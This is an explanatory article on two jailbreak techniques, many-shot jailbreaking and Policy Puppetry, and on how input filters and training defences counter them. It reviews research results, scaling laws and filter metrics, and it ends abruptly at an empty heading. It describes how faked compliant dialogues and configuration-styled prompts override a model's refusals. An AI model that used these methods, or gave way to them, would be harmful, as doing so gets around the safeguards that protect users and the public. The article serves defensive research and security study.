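# How many-shot jailbreaking and Policy Puppetry work, and how input filters detect them

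## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the place of the input filter

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this training teaches it to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking and Policy Puppetry are two types of jailbreak that an attacker can use just by sending the model text, without access to its internals. Some operators therefore use an input filter, which is any check on a prompt before the model answers it.

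The first public account of many-shot jailbreaking was *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It was published on 2 April 2024 with a research paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), which later appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The attacker writes a long invented dialogue into a single prompt, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. Each example question and answer is called a shot. Anthropic found that the model still refuses after a handful of shots but tends to continue the pattern and answer after a very large number (the tests went up to 256). In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the effect on a small open model from Meta. They point out that the first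 study had found it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so one company's training method or prompt format is unlikely to be the cause. Panickssery was also an author of the first paper, so the reproduction is not fully independent.

HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, published Policy Puppetry in April 2025. The attacker writes a request so that the model reads it as policy or configuration, like the structured files that hold a program's settings. HiddenLayer combined this with role-play and reported that it worked on models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The firm called the technique universal, though according to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, some models required minor adjustments to the prompt. HiddenLayer concluded that models cannot monitor themselves and need additional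 security tools. That may be right, but as a security firm it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### One question on its way through a deployed system

Both techniques work through the text that reaches the model, so it helps to know how an ordinary question gets there. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of a chatbot for company accounts in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The chatbot's developer has given it a standing instruction: "You are a helpful financial assistant. Be concise." A user has asked for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and the chatbot has replied that it was $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. The user then asks about "their operating cash flow".

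The standing instruction is the system prompt. It goes before everything else the model receives, and the user normally does not see it. The application also searches a database and finds two documents on ACME's results. An input filter can then check the prompt. The filter may be as simple as a list of forbidden words, or it may be a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It should let a question about cash flow through. If the filter flags a prompt, the operator can block it, end the conversation or alter the text before the model receives it.

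The operator also decides which text the filter checks. Checking only the newest message takes little compute, but the filter then misses anything hidden in the two documents.

The word "their" in the user's question makes sense only with the earlier exchange, so the application sends the model the whole conversation again: system prompt, earlier question and answer, documents and new question. It puts role tags around each part to show whether the text comes from the system, the user or the assistant. The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. According to Anthropic, the typical window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take a million or more, the length of several long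 novels. A prompt with hundreds of example dialogues would not have fitted in the earlier models' context windows.

How the model responds to the sequence depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of internet text. They then train it on human-written model answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of replies that human raters preferred. Safety training happens mostly in these later stages, when the text already has role tags. Ackerman and Panickssery describe what the model learns from each tag. Text with the system tag is authoritative, and during training the model never sees a system prompt that orders something bad. Text with the assistant tag shows the model behaving properly, following the user's instructions within limits. Text from users and tools can be anything, including rude or harmful. Some developers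 also train an explicit instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt ranks above the user and the user above documents and tool results.

All of this is learned habit. An ordinary program handles commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both through one, and NIST traces many of these systems' security problems to that fact. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", makes the same point in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), writing that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. In 2026 he highlighted *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which he reads as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from what a user typed, even when role tags mark each. Policy Puppetry exploits this weakness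 by making a user's text look like configuration, which can give it an authority that its tag should deny it.

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Ackerman and Panickssery give the standard example of a model that sees a list of English words with their French translations and then translates the next English word without being asked. Something similar probably happens in the finance chat, where the first answer gave a figure and compared it with the year before, so the model is likely to answer the cash-flow question in the same form. Users rely on this ability all the time. Anthropic regards many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning, and found that the jailbreak's effectiveness grows with the number of examples along the same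 kind of curve as performance on harmless tasks.

Once the model has written its reply, an output filter may check it before the user sees it. Meta's free safety tools filter both input and output. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a small model named Prompt Guard inspects the incoming prompt for attacks, while a second, Llama Guard, checks both the prompt and the reply against a list of hazards. An output filter can catch a dangerous answer no matter how the attacker obtained it. An input filter has to judge the request alone, without knowing whether the model would have refused it. But it can stop an attack before the model has done anything, which matters once a model can send e-mail or run code.

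### Two terms that overlap

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. He meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. People soon began to use the term for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave, and Willison (2024) objected in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He worried that a developer who thinks prompt injection means coaxing a recipe for napalm out of a chatbot would leave the problem to the company that made the model, and then build an e-mail assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's e-mail.

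If a user gets the finance chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, that is a jailbreak, because the model was trained to refuse such requests for safety reasons. If the user instead gets it to abandon finance and write love poems, that is direct prompt injection. No safety rule is broken, but the model has followed the user's text against the developer's wishes. A line in one of the two documents telling the model to praise ACME's shares would be indirect prompt injection, and the victim would be the user, who asked an honest question and gets a planted answer.

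Standards bodies and vendors differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST uses a broader category, the direct prompting attack, for any attack a system's own user makes through prompts. The category includes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, and NIST allows that one input can be both. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists jailbreaks and prompt injections side by side as "prompt attacks". SC Media reports that OWASP's definition of prompt injection was close to jailbreaking in 2023 and had widened considerably by 2025.

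Many-shot jailbreaking is clearly a jailbreak, since a user types it to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse, and it works whether or not a developer has written a system prompt. Policy Puppetry is harder to classify. HiddenLayer, and then Forbes (2025), called it a prompt injection technique, but most people would call the harmful content that HiddenLayer obtained with it (on mass violence, for example) the product of a jailbreak. HiddenLayer also says that attackers can use it to get past a developer's system prompt, and that it is especially effective when tailored to a particular one. The same style of prompt can therefore be a jailbreak, a direct prompt injection, or both at once. The terms overlap because "jailbreak" refers to what the attacker obtains, and "prompt injection" to whose instructions the attacker's text overrides.

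The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection affects what a filter has to detect. A request for forbidden content usually has to mention the subject somewhere, and a many-shot prompt is full of harmful questions and answers, so a guard model trained to spot dangerous topics has something to find. A prompt that cancels the finance assistant's instructions may contain no alarming words, so the filter has to recognise an attempt to give orders. Whether an order is legitimate depends on who gives it. A user can legitimately ask a shopping assistant to recommend one product above all others, but the same sentence is an attack if it appears on a web page the assistant reads.

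Meta's first filter of this kind was designed to take account of where text came from. Its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists three labels, "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", with "injection" meant for commands that appear out of place, as in third-party data. The filter's successor, according to *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, labels text only as benign or malicious and concentrates on explicit attacks. That is simpler to use, but the operator has to keep track of where the text came from. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, complains that product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks it covers. Buyers should ask, since a good result on commands planted in web pages is no evidence that a filter detects 256-shot dialogues.

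### Measuring a filter

Three rates recur in the published tests. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden output. Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The invented counts below are for a filter that blocks everything it flags.

| | Sent | Flagged and blocked | Let through | Forbidden answers |
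|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 200 | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless prompts | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |

Recall is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The attack success rate for the whole system is 8 out of 200, or 4%, because the model refused 12 of the 20 attacks that got past the filter. Counting only those 20 attacks would give a success rate of 40%, so the denominator is always worth checking. The success rate can also depend on who decides whether an answer is forbidden. Ackerman and Panickssery, for instance, had two language models decide.

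Recall alone does not determine how safe the system is. Suppose that without a filter the model would have answered 80 of the 200 attacks. That is 40%, the same share as among the 20 attacks the filter missed in the table, so the missed attacks were no more dangerous than the rest. But NIST warns that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. If the model had answered 18 of the 20 missed attacks, the filter would still have a recall of 90%, but the attack success rate would have risen from 4% to 9%.

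Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. An attacker with a 4% chance on each attempt has a better than even chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. In practice they are not, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better. Because of this sort of persistence, Willison distrusts products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing grade in web security. He was writing about assistants with access to private data, where a single success can empty a mailbox. The damage from a jailbreak depends on what the answer contains and whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere.

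## How repeated examples override safety training

A model can pick up a manner as well as a task through in-context learning. If the assistant in a conversation has answered ten questions in rhyme, the eleventh answer will probably rhyme too, even though nobody asked for verse. The most likely continuation depends on what sort of assistant the transcript seems to record, and ten rhyming answers are good evidence that this assistant answers in rhyme.

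Many-shot jailbreaking gives the model the same kind of evidence about compliance. Safety training works like a prior assumption that the assistant in any transcript refuses dangerous requests. Each shot is a counterexample in which the assistant complies. The model has no separate record of what it actually said, so a few hundred invented replies can outweigh the assumption. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window.

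### The tests on Claude 2.0 and four other models

Anthropic ran most of its experiments on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, with three sets of questions. The first contained requests that break the large developers' usage policies, such as help with fraud or disinformation. The second contained yes-or-no questions from a personality test, where the wrong answer indicates a trait such as psychopathy or narcissism. The third contained innocent questions on topics such as guitars or cooking. On these, the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user.

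The basic form of the attack required access to the API, the interface other programs use to call the model. The chat sites of the time, ChatGPT and Claude.ai, did not let users insert invented turns of dialogue.

For the policy-breaking requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
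| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anthropic says that on Claude 2.0 the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" overstates the result for these requests, since at 205 shots the model still gave no harmful reply in 27% to 61% of cases, depending on the category. The word is more accurate for the other two sets, where the rate of insults passed 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at 256, and answers on the personality test became almost uniformly bad beyond 128.

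Across the four categories combined, Anthropic saw no plateau in the rate of harmful replies, even with the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. The rate for discriminatory content, however, rose by only three points between 128 and 205 shots. The researchers used Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, to sort harmful replies from refusals. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases, so classification errors cannot account for a rise in harmful replies from almost none to more than half.

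The comparison of models from different developers used only the personality test. About 128 shots made Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers nearly every time. The weakness was widespread, but this is weaker evidence that the attack can extract dangerous instructions, because a one-word questionnaire answer is much easier to change than a page of detailed help that the model was trained to withhold.

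The examples did not have to be on the same subject as the final question. When the final request was for deceptive content, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. Anthropic found broadly the same pattern in most categories, though using other subjects usually weakened the attack somewhat. This fits the idea that the model is inferring a type of assistant. An assistant that complies with every sort of harmful request will presumably comply with the next one, whereas one that has only produced bigoted remarks may be willing to produce only those. Defenders therefore can't assume that the examples in an attack will share a subject with the final question.

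A separate part of the same team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier attack in the benchmark's published results had succeeded 2% of the time on the same model. The 31% is near the bottom of the range for 128 shots in the table above, so the exact rate depends on the choice of requests and on the judge, here GPT-4. Anthropic calls this work an unofficial attempt at replication. The original experiments have no error bars, and outsiders cannot rerun most of them because the models and data are proprietary.

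### The power law

Counts of harmful replies are not very informative for short prompts, because at 4 shots nearly every count is zero whether or not the attack is making progress. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, with the sign changed. An answer that is certain scores 0, and the score rises as the answer becomes less likely. The model does not have to produce the answer, but the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities. Google's models are missing from the comparison because their probabilities were not available.

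On every task the average score fell along the same type of curve as the number of shots grew:

expected negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and "expected" means averaged over many questions and many selections of examples. C sets the starting height of the curve. A larger C means the model is less likely to give the harmful answer when it has seen few examples. The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly further examples lower the score. K is the floor that the score approaches as the attacker adds examples.

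This is a power law, so multiplying n by a given factor always shrinks the first term by the same proportion. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Researchers call C the intercept because it is the line's height at one shot, and α the slope because it is the line's steepness.

The table shows an invented case in which the harmful answer is a single word, with C = 8, α = 0.3 and K = 0. The last column shows a better-protected model with C = 16 and the same α.

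| Shots | Score with C = 8 | Probability of the harmful answer with C = 8 | Score with C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.03% | 16.0 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 1.4% | 8.6 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 22% | 3.0 |

Increasing the number of shots from 1 to 8 lowers the score by 46%, and increasing it from 8 to 64 lowers the score by 46% again. The attack gets steadily stronger, but each step requires a much longer prompt than the one before.

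Doubling C doubles the score in every row, but an attacker can offset this by using 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is 2^(1/0.3), or about 10 times as many. The model with C = 8 reaches a score of 2.3 at 64 shots, and the model with C = 16 reaches it at about 645. The second model therefore never reaches that score if only 200 examples fit in the context window, but it does if the window holds thousands.

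Lowering α helps more at long lengths. If α were 0.15 instead of 0.3, with C still at 8, a score of 2.3 would take 64² = 4,096 shots instead of 64, and the gap would widen for lower scores. At α = 0, extra examples would have no effect. Anthropic therefore judges defences mainly by how they change the slope. It found that ordinary safety training raises the intercept but leaves the slope largely unchanged.

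The scores in the real experiments are harder to convert into success rates than those in the invented case, because a long answer contains hundreds of tokens and the probability of any exact wording is tiny. For the policy-breaking requests, the scores were in the hundreds even at shot counts where Claude 2.0 was already giving harmful replies fairly often. The law describes how the odds change, but finding how often an attack succeeds requires counting harmful replies.

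When Anthropic changed the layout of the invented dialogue, the intercept moved substantially but the slope hardly changed. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to measure the typical difference between activations at user tags and at assistant tags, then tested conversations in which unrelated words replaced those tags. Within the first few exchanges, the activations at each substitute word came to resemble those at the tag it had replaced, so the model could distinguish the speakers from context. Developers therefore cannot rely on the official role tags alone to stop the model from treating invented replies as its own.

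Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same score. Anthropic suggests this is because larger models tend to be better at learning from examples in general. It found the result worrying because larger models could also do the most damage. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the paper's best-fitting formula for two harmless benchmarks had the same slope at every size, and only the intercept changed. The same formula did not fit the results from the psychopathy questions.

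The simple law also fails at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite even though a model given no examples still has some chance of complying. Anthropic tried a variant, C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, in which the extra constant n_c keeps the score finite at zero shots. The variant fitted better when there were few examples, but the researchers concede that this might be only because it has one more constant to adjust. The law's predictions are most reliable within the measured range of shots.

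### The evidence for ordinary in-context learning

Anthropic found the same kind of curve on six benchmarks of harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles, trivia and common sense. A customer who pastes in 200 correctly labelled invoices wants the model to learn the pattern from them. If the jailbreak relies on the same mechanism, developers will find it hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging that useful skill.

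The similarity suggests a shared mechanism but does not prove one. Power laws are common in language model research, including in how error falls with model size and training data, so two processes can both follow power laws with little else in common. Anthropic also ran the harmless benchmarks on the base model for Claude 2.0, before the later training stages, but ran the attacks on the finished model. It claims only "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related.

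The researchers also asked whether a known mechanism inside language models would produce such a curve. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, help to continue patterns. When a token appears for a second time, the head finds what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more likely. Anthropic built a simplified mathematical model around this idea. In the model, information about each example collects at the example's last token, a single head averages the information at those tokens, and the rest of the network uses that average to answer the final question.

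An average of n random examples fluctuates around its long-run value, with a variance proportional to 1/n. To a first approximation, the fluctuations above and below cancel out in the expected result, leaving an effect that depends on the variance. The attack's expected success therefore approaches its limit in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The head also gives some of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, and this share falls roughly as 1/n as examples are added, which leads to the same power law. We would therefore expect a power law from a head that averages over examples. Whether real models work this way is an open question, because the researchers left testing on actual networks to later work.

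Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started from a theory of inference and derived the curve from it. They treat the model as if it held a prior probability for each task or behaviour it might be continuing, and updated those probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each example. With just two candidates, an assistant that complies and one that refuses, the rule is short:

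odds of compliance after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more likely the compliant assistant is to produce an example than the refusing one. If the prior odds of compliance are one in a million and r is 2, the odds are about one in a thousand after 10 examples, about even after 20, and about a thousand to one after 30. Stronger safety training that cut the prior odds by another factor of a thousand would delay this sequence by only 10 examples.

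Real examples vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues added a constant for how efficiently the model learns from each one. They fitted the resulting law, along with the power law, its bounded variant and a logistic curve, to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were reasoning benchmarks, personality questions and many-shot prompts built from HarmBench. All four curves fitted about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore claim only that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, not that language models are Bayesian learners.

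That near-tie matters in practice because the two laws differ on how a better starting point changes the number of examples an attack needs. In the Bayesian law, a lower prior adds a fixed number of examples, while in the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number. Both laws predict that an attack with enough examples will eventually succeed, though the power law does so only if its floor K is low. The number needed for a given model has to be measured.

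Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian version to examine what safety training changes. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In their fits, the trained version started with a lower prior for the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the probability of those behaviours still rose to its maximum. They conclude that the training made harmful compliance less expected without removing the model's knowledge of how to do it. They suggest that this may be because developers use much less computing power for safety training than for the first stage of training.

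*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that harmful examples move the model's internal representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal, and that the shift depends on the number of shots. The paper argues that this effect resembles fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights through further training. If so, a long prompt can temporarily achieve what would otherwise require access to the weights. The comparison depends on a mathematical approximation, though, and the change in representation may accompany the jailbreak without causing it.

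### The case that length matters more than the examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) pose the most serious challenge to this explanation in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They tested the open models Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. For the final questions, they used 50 clearly harmful requests, after discarding any that models would answer without an attack. They repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, and measured the share of successful attacks directly, with GPT-4o as the judge.

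Kim and colleagues found ranges in which success fell as the number of examples rose, before rising again near the limit of the context window. If the model learned from each example, more examples should always help. They also filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, and success followed the length much more closely than the count. Mixing harmful topics had no consistent advantage over using a single topic. The result hardest to explain by in-context learning is that harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler could work.

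A model cannot infer from harmless text that it is playing a harmful assistant. Kim and colleagues suggest that long prompts make the model generally more inclined to answer, whatever the examples contain, and that its safety behaviour becomes inconsistent as the context grows. One plausible reason is that most safety training uses short conversations, so a novel-length prompt is unlike the conversations in which the model learned to refuse.

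The design of these experiments limits what they show. In most of them, the prompt also contained an instruction meant to undermine the model's safety behaviour. When a harmless instruction replaced it, the models mostly kept refusing until the prompt neared the maximum length. The padding may therefore have worked by weakening the model's resistance to a second attack already in the prompt. That is still a vulnerability, but a different one from learning by example.

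Length alone also does not explain the results on Claude 2.0, where a long series of examples about discrimination did not produce deceptive content but an equally long series on varied subjects did. Examples probably change what the model predicts the assistant will do, and great length probably also weakens refusals in general. The relative strength of these effects may well differ between a commercial model from 2023 and open models from 2024.

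The fits by Arora and colleagues do not settle the matter, because the study measured the probability of set responses rather than the success of attacks. It also discarded the last 10% of each context window, where many models deteriorate. Kim and colleagues found the steepest rise in successful attacks near the end of the window, so a smooth curve over the first 90% does not rule out a different pattern there.

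### Measurements on newer models

The five models in the original comparison are now mainly of historical interest, and the rates for Claude 2.0 are not a reliable guide to models on sale today. When Anthropic published the attack in April 2024, it said it had already put some mitigations in place on its own systems and had briefed other developers.

Several later studies found the effect in newer models too. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model released after the attack became public, and it followed the same power law. *PANDAS* (2025) tested open models of a similar size and found that success does not always rise with the number of shots, possibly because some developers had by then trained their models against long-prompt attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that adding many-shot text made another attack considerably faster on Claude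 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model. None of these studies gives a success rate for the plain attack, with hundreds of harmful examples, on a leading model of 2026.

The closest evidence on recent models concerns emergent misalignment, a related effect in which bad behaviour in one narrow area spreads to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with far fewer examples than many-shot jailbreaking uses. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of harmful advice, on risky investments or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They presented the same advice either as replies by the assistant or as documents for the model to consult.

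When the advice appeared as the assistant's own replies, the share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher for investments and 32 points higher for sports. When the advice appeared in the documents, the share stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice that the researchers tried, and it remained when they dropped every question close to finance, physical risk or medicine. The effect disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases, so the layout alone did not cause it. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading confirmed the main difference.

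This experiment isolates the step that the in-context-learning account depends on, though it was not a jailbreak test, since the questions were harmless and the model had no reason to refuse them. The harmful words were the same in both versions, and the model's responses changed depending on whether it treated those words as behaviour to continue. The prompt contained only eight examples, so its length cannot explain the change.

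The result varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points on the investment advice. It also largely ignored harmful text in tool output, even with a request to continue in the same manner, whereas Gemini followed that too. Liu and colleagues also screened GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other commercial and open models, and several of the models they tested showed no gap. Some developers may have trained this tendency out of their models, at least for short prompts. Eight examples are too few to tell whether it would return at 256, since Claude 2.0 also gave almost no harmful replies to policy-breaking requests with eight examples.

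## Training the model and rewriting the prompt against many-shot attacks

Developers can train the model to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Developers and operators can also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, for example by deleting role tags from the user's text or adding a warning. Unlike a filter that blocks a suspicious prompt, a rewriting defence still lets the model answer.

Under the power law, a defence that raises only the intercept forces attackers to use longer prompts, while one that flattens the slope stops the attack from becoming more effective as prompts get longer. Anthropic accepts that the first kind may be enough for a model with a limited context window, but attackers can shorten the prompt they need by combining methods. When Anthropic added a second, unrelated jailbreak to its many-shot prompts, Claude 2.0 gave more harmful replies about illegal and regulated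 goods at every prompt length.

Even with a flat slope, the model may comply when given no examples, so the intercept should ideally be high as well. Raising K, the floor that the score approaches, would also limit the attack, but Anthropic saw no significant change in K during its training runs.

### Training Claude against the attack

Anthropic first tested whether more of the safety training developers already use would stop the attack. It measured the attack at several points during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and during reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. Reinforcement learning can also change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words, which could have caused part of the rise. To check this, Anthropic varied the temperature, a setting that controls this spread. This moved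 the intercept much less than the training had.

They then trained the model on the attack, with prompts of 1 to 10 shots. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and the model learned to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. The longest training run used about a billion tokens. In tests with up to 30 shots, the intercept had risen again but the exponent had hardly changed, so harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely at about the same rate.

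By contrast, after enough training, adding more examples of good behaviour to the prompt no longer made a good answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave good answers without them. The training had improved the model's default behaviour but hadn't taught it to ignore a bad pattern in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning on examples of the attack had much the same result. Anthropic took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training mix with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. A separate model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose, but the exponent did not change. Anthropic suggests that a qualitatively different training method might work, but expects that developers would find it hard to avoid damaging the model in other ways.

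### Fine-tuning and tag removal on Llama

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of their defences deletes the official role tags from the user's text, so that an invented dialogue looks less like real turns of conversation. Only the model's host can do this. They assumed attackers would respond by making up substitute tags, and tested the defence against prompts with such tags.

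The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Many were many-shot attacks followed by either a refusal or an answer free of insults. Half of the attacks used the official tags and half used substitutes. The training set also included ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

The researchers then tested the model with 100 attacks from each of four sets. The first set of harmful questions and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, and the other two sets came from new sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The table shows how often the attacks got an inappropriate answer at 48 shots (28 for the third set of questions) and gives a range where the judges disagreed.

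| Test set | No defence | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Tag removal alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful questions, but more than half of the insult attacks still worked. Fine-tuning was effective on all four sets, including the two from new sources. The examples did not cause all of the remaining failures, since the fine-tuned model also gave inappropriate answers to 2% to 4% of the first set's questions when the prompt contained no examples.

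These rates apply to one length, so Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the slope, which is how much the logarithm of the score changes each time the number of shots doubles. A negative slope means more examples make harmful answers more likely. With tags removed, the slopes were −0.022, −0.003 and −0.007 on the three sets of harmful questions, significantly flatter than with the tags in place. On insults the slope was −0.013 with or without the tags. After fine-tuning, it was +0.010 and +0.002 on the second and third sets of questions and +0.001 on insults, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. On these three sets, harmful answers at full length were less likely with both defences than with either alone.

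Fine-tuning was least successful at flattening the slope on the first set, where it was still −0.011, even though that set came from the same source as the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that this attack would begin to work at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. An attacker could probably send a prompt that long. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

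The fine-tuning seems to have done little damage. On 200 harmless prompts that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused less often than the original, and it still refused toxic requests. It also did as well as the original at labelling the digits in strings of ones and zeros, a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence that the model's in-context learning is intact in general, because the task is artificial and the training data had included number puzzles. A test with a few hundred labelled invoices would be more informative for a business.

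In long harmless conversations, the judges found both models' replies appropriate but preferred the original's. On one set of real users' conversations, they favoured the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the preference to style, since the fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. They expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

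They also tried adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations to mark the difference between user and assistant. The pattern was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use. Training the model to predict the invented harmful replies as well as the proper final one flattened the slope, but they dropped this method because it might have taught the model the bad behaviour.

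### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anthropic | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–49 for harmful questions, 8–65 for insults |
| Shots in tests | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Attacks in the training data | Harmless and harmful examples in eight combinations | Harmful examples, half with substitute tags |
| Effect on the slope | Little or none | Much flatter, and no longer negative on three of four sets |

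The most important difference is probably prompt length. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts no longer than those in training, while Anthropic tested prompts up to three times as long as its longest training prompt. Fine-tuning may flatten the slope only over the lengths the model was trained on. Both results could then be correct, and the flat slopes on Llama would be weak evidence about a 200-shot attack.

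Length may not explain everything, though. If training on 1 to 10 shots had flattened the slope within that range, Anthropic's scores should have stayed level up to about 10 shots and then started to fall, but the paper reports no such change in slope.

Ackerman and Panickssery write that without the substitute tags in their training data, the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. Varied tags may well teach a model to recognise the attack by its content instead of its formatting. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show whether the tags caused the difference in results.

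The choice of model could matter too. Larger Claude models learned faster from examples on many tasks, so the slope may be easier to flatten on a small model. Similarly, Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that tag removal worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar tags. On Claude 2.0, however, changing the tags seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the new format was unlike the conversations in its safety training.

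The amount of training is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's longest run used about a billion tokens, whereas 4,000 examples that each fit in 8,192 tokens contain at most 33 million. The scoring methods are also an unlikely explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery averaged the score over the tokens of each answer and Anthropic summed it, which changes the intercept but should have little effect on the slope.

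To settle the question, researchers would need to fine-tune the same model on short and long attacks, with and without substitute tags, and test each version at several hundred shots. For now, the evidence supports fine-tuning as a defence only at the lengths that the training covered. Developers of models with million-token windows would have to train on very long attacks or hope that the effect extends further than these two studies showed. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can also undo the training.

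### Example refusals and warning text

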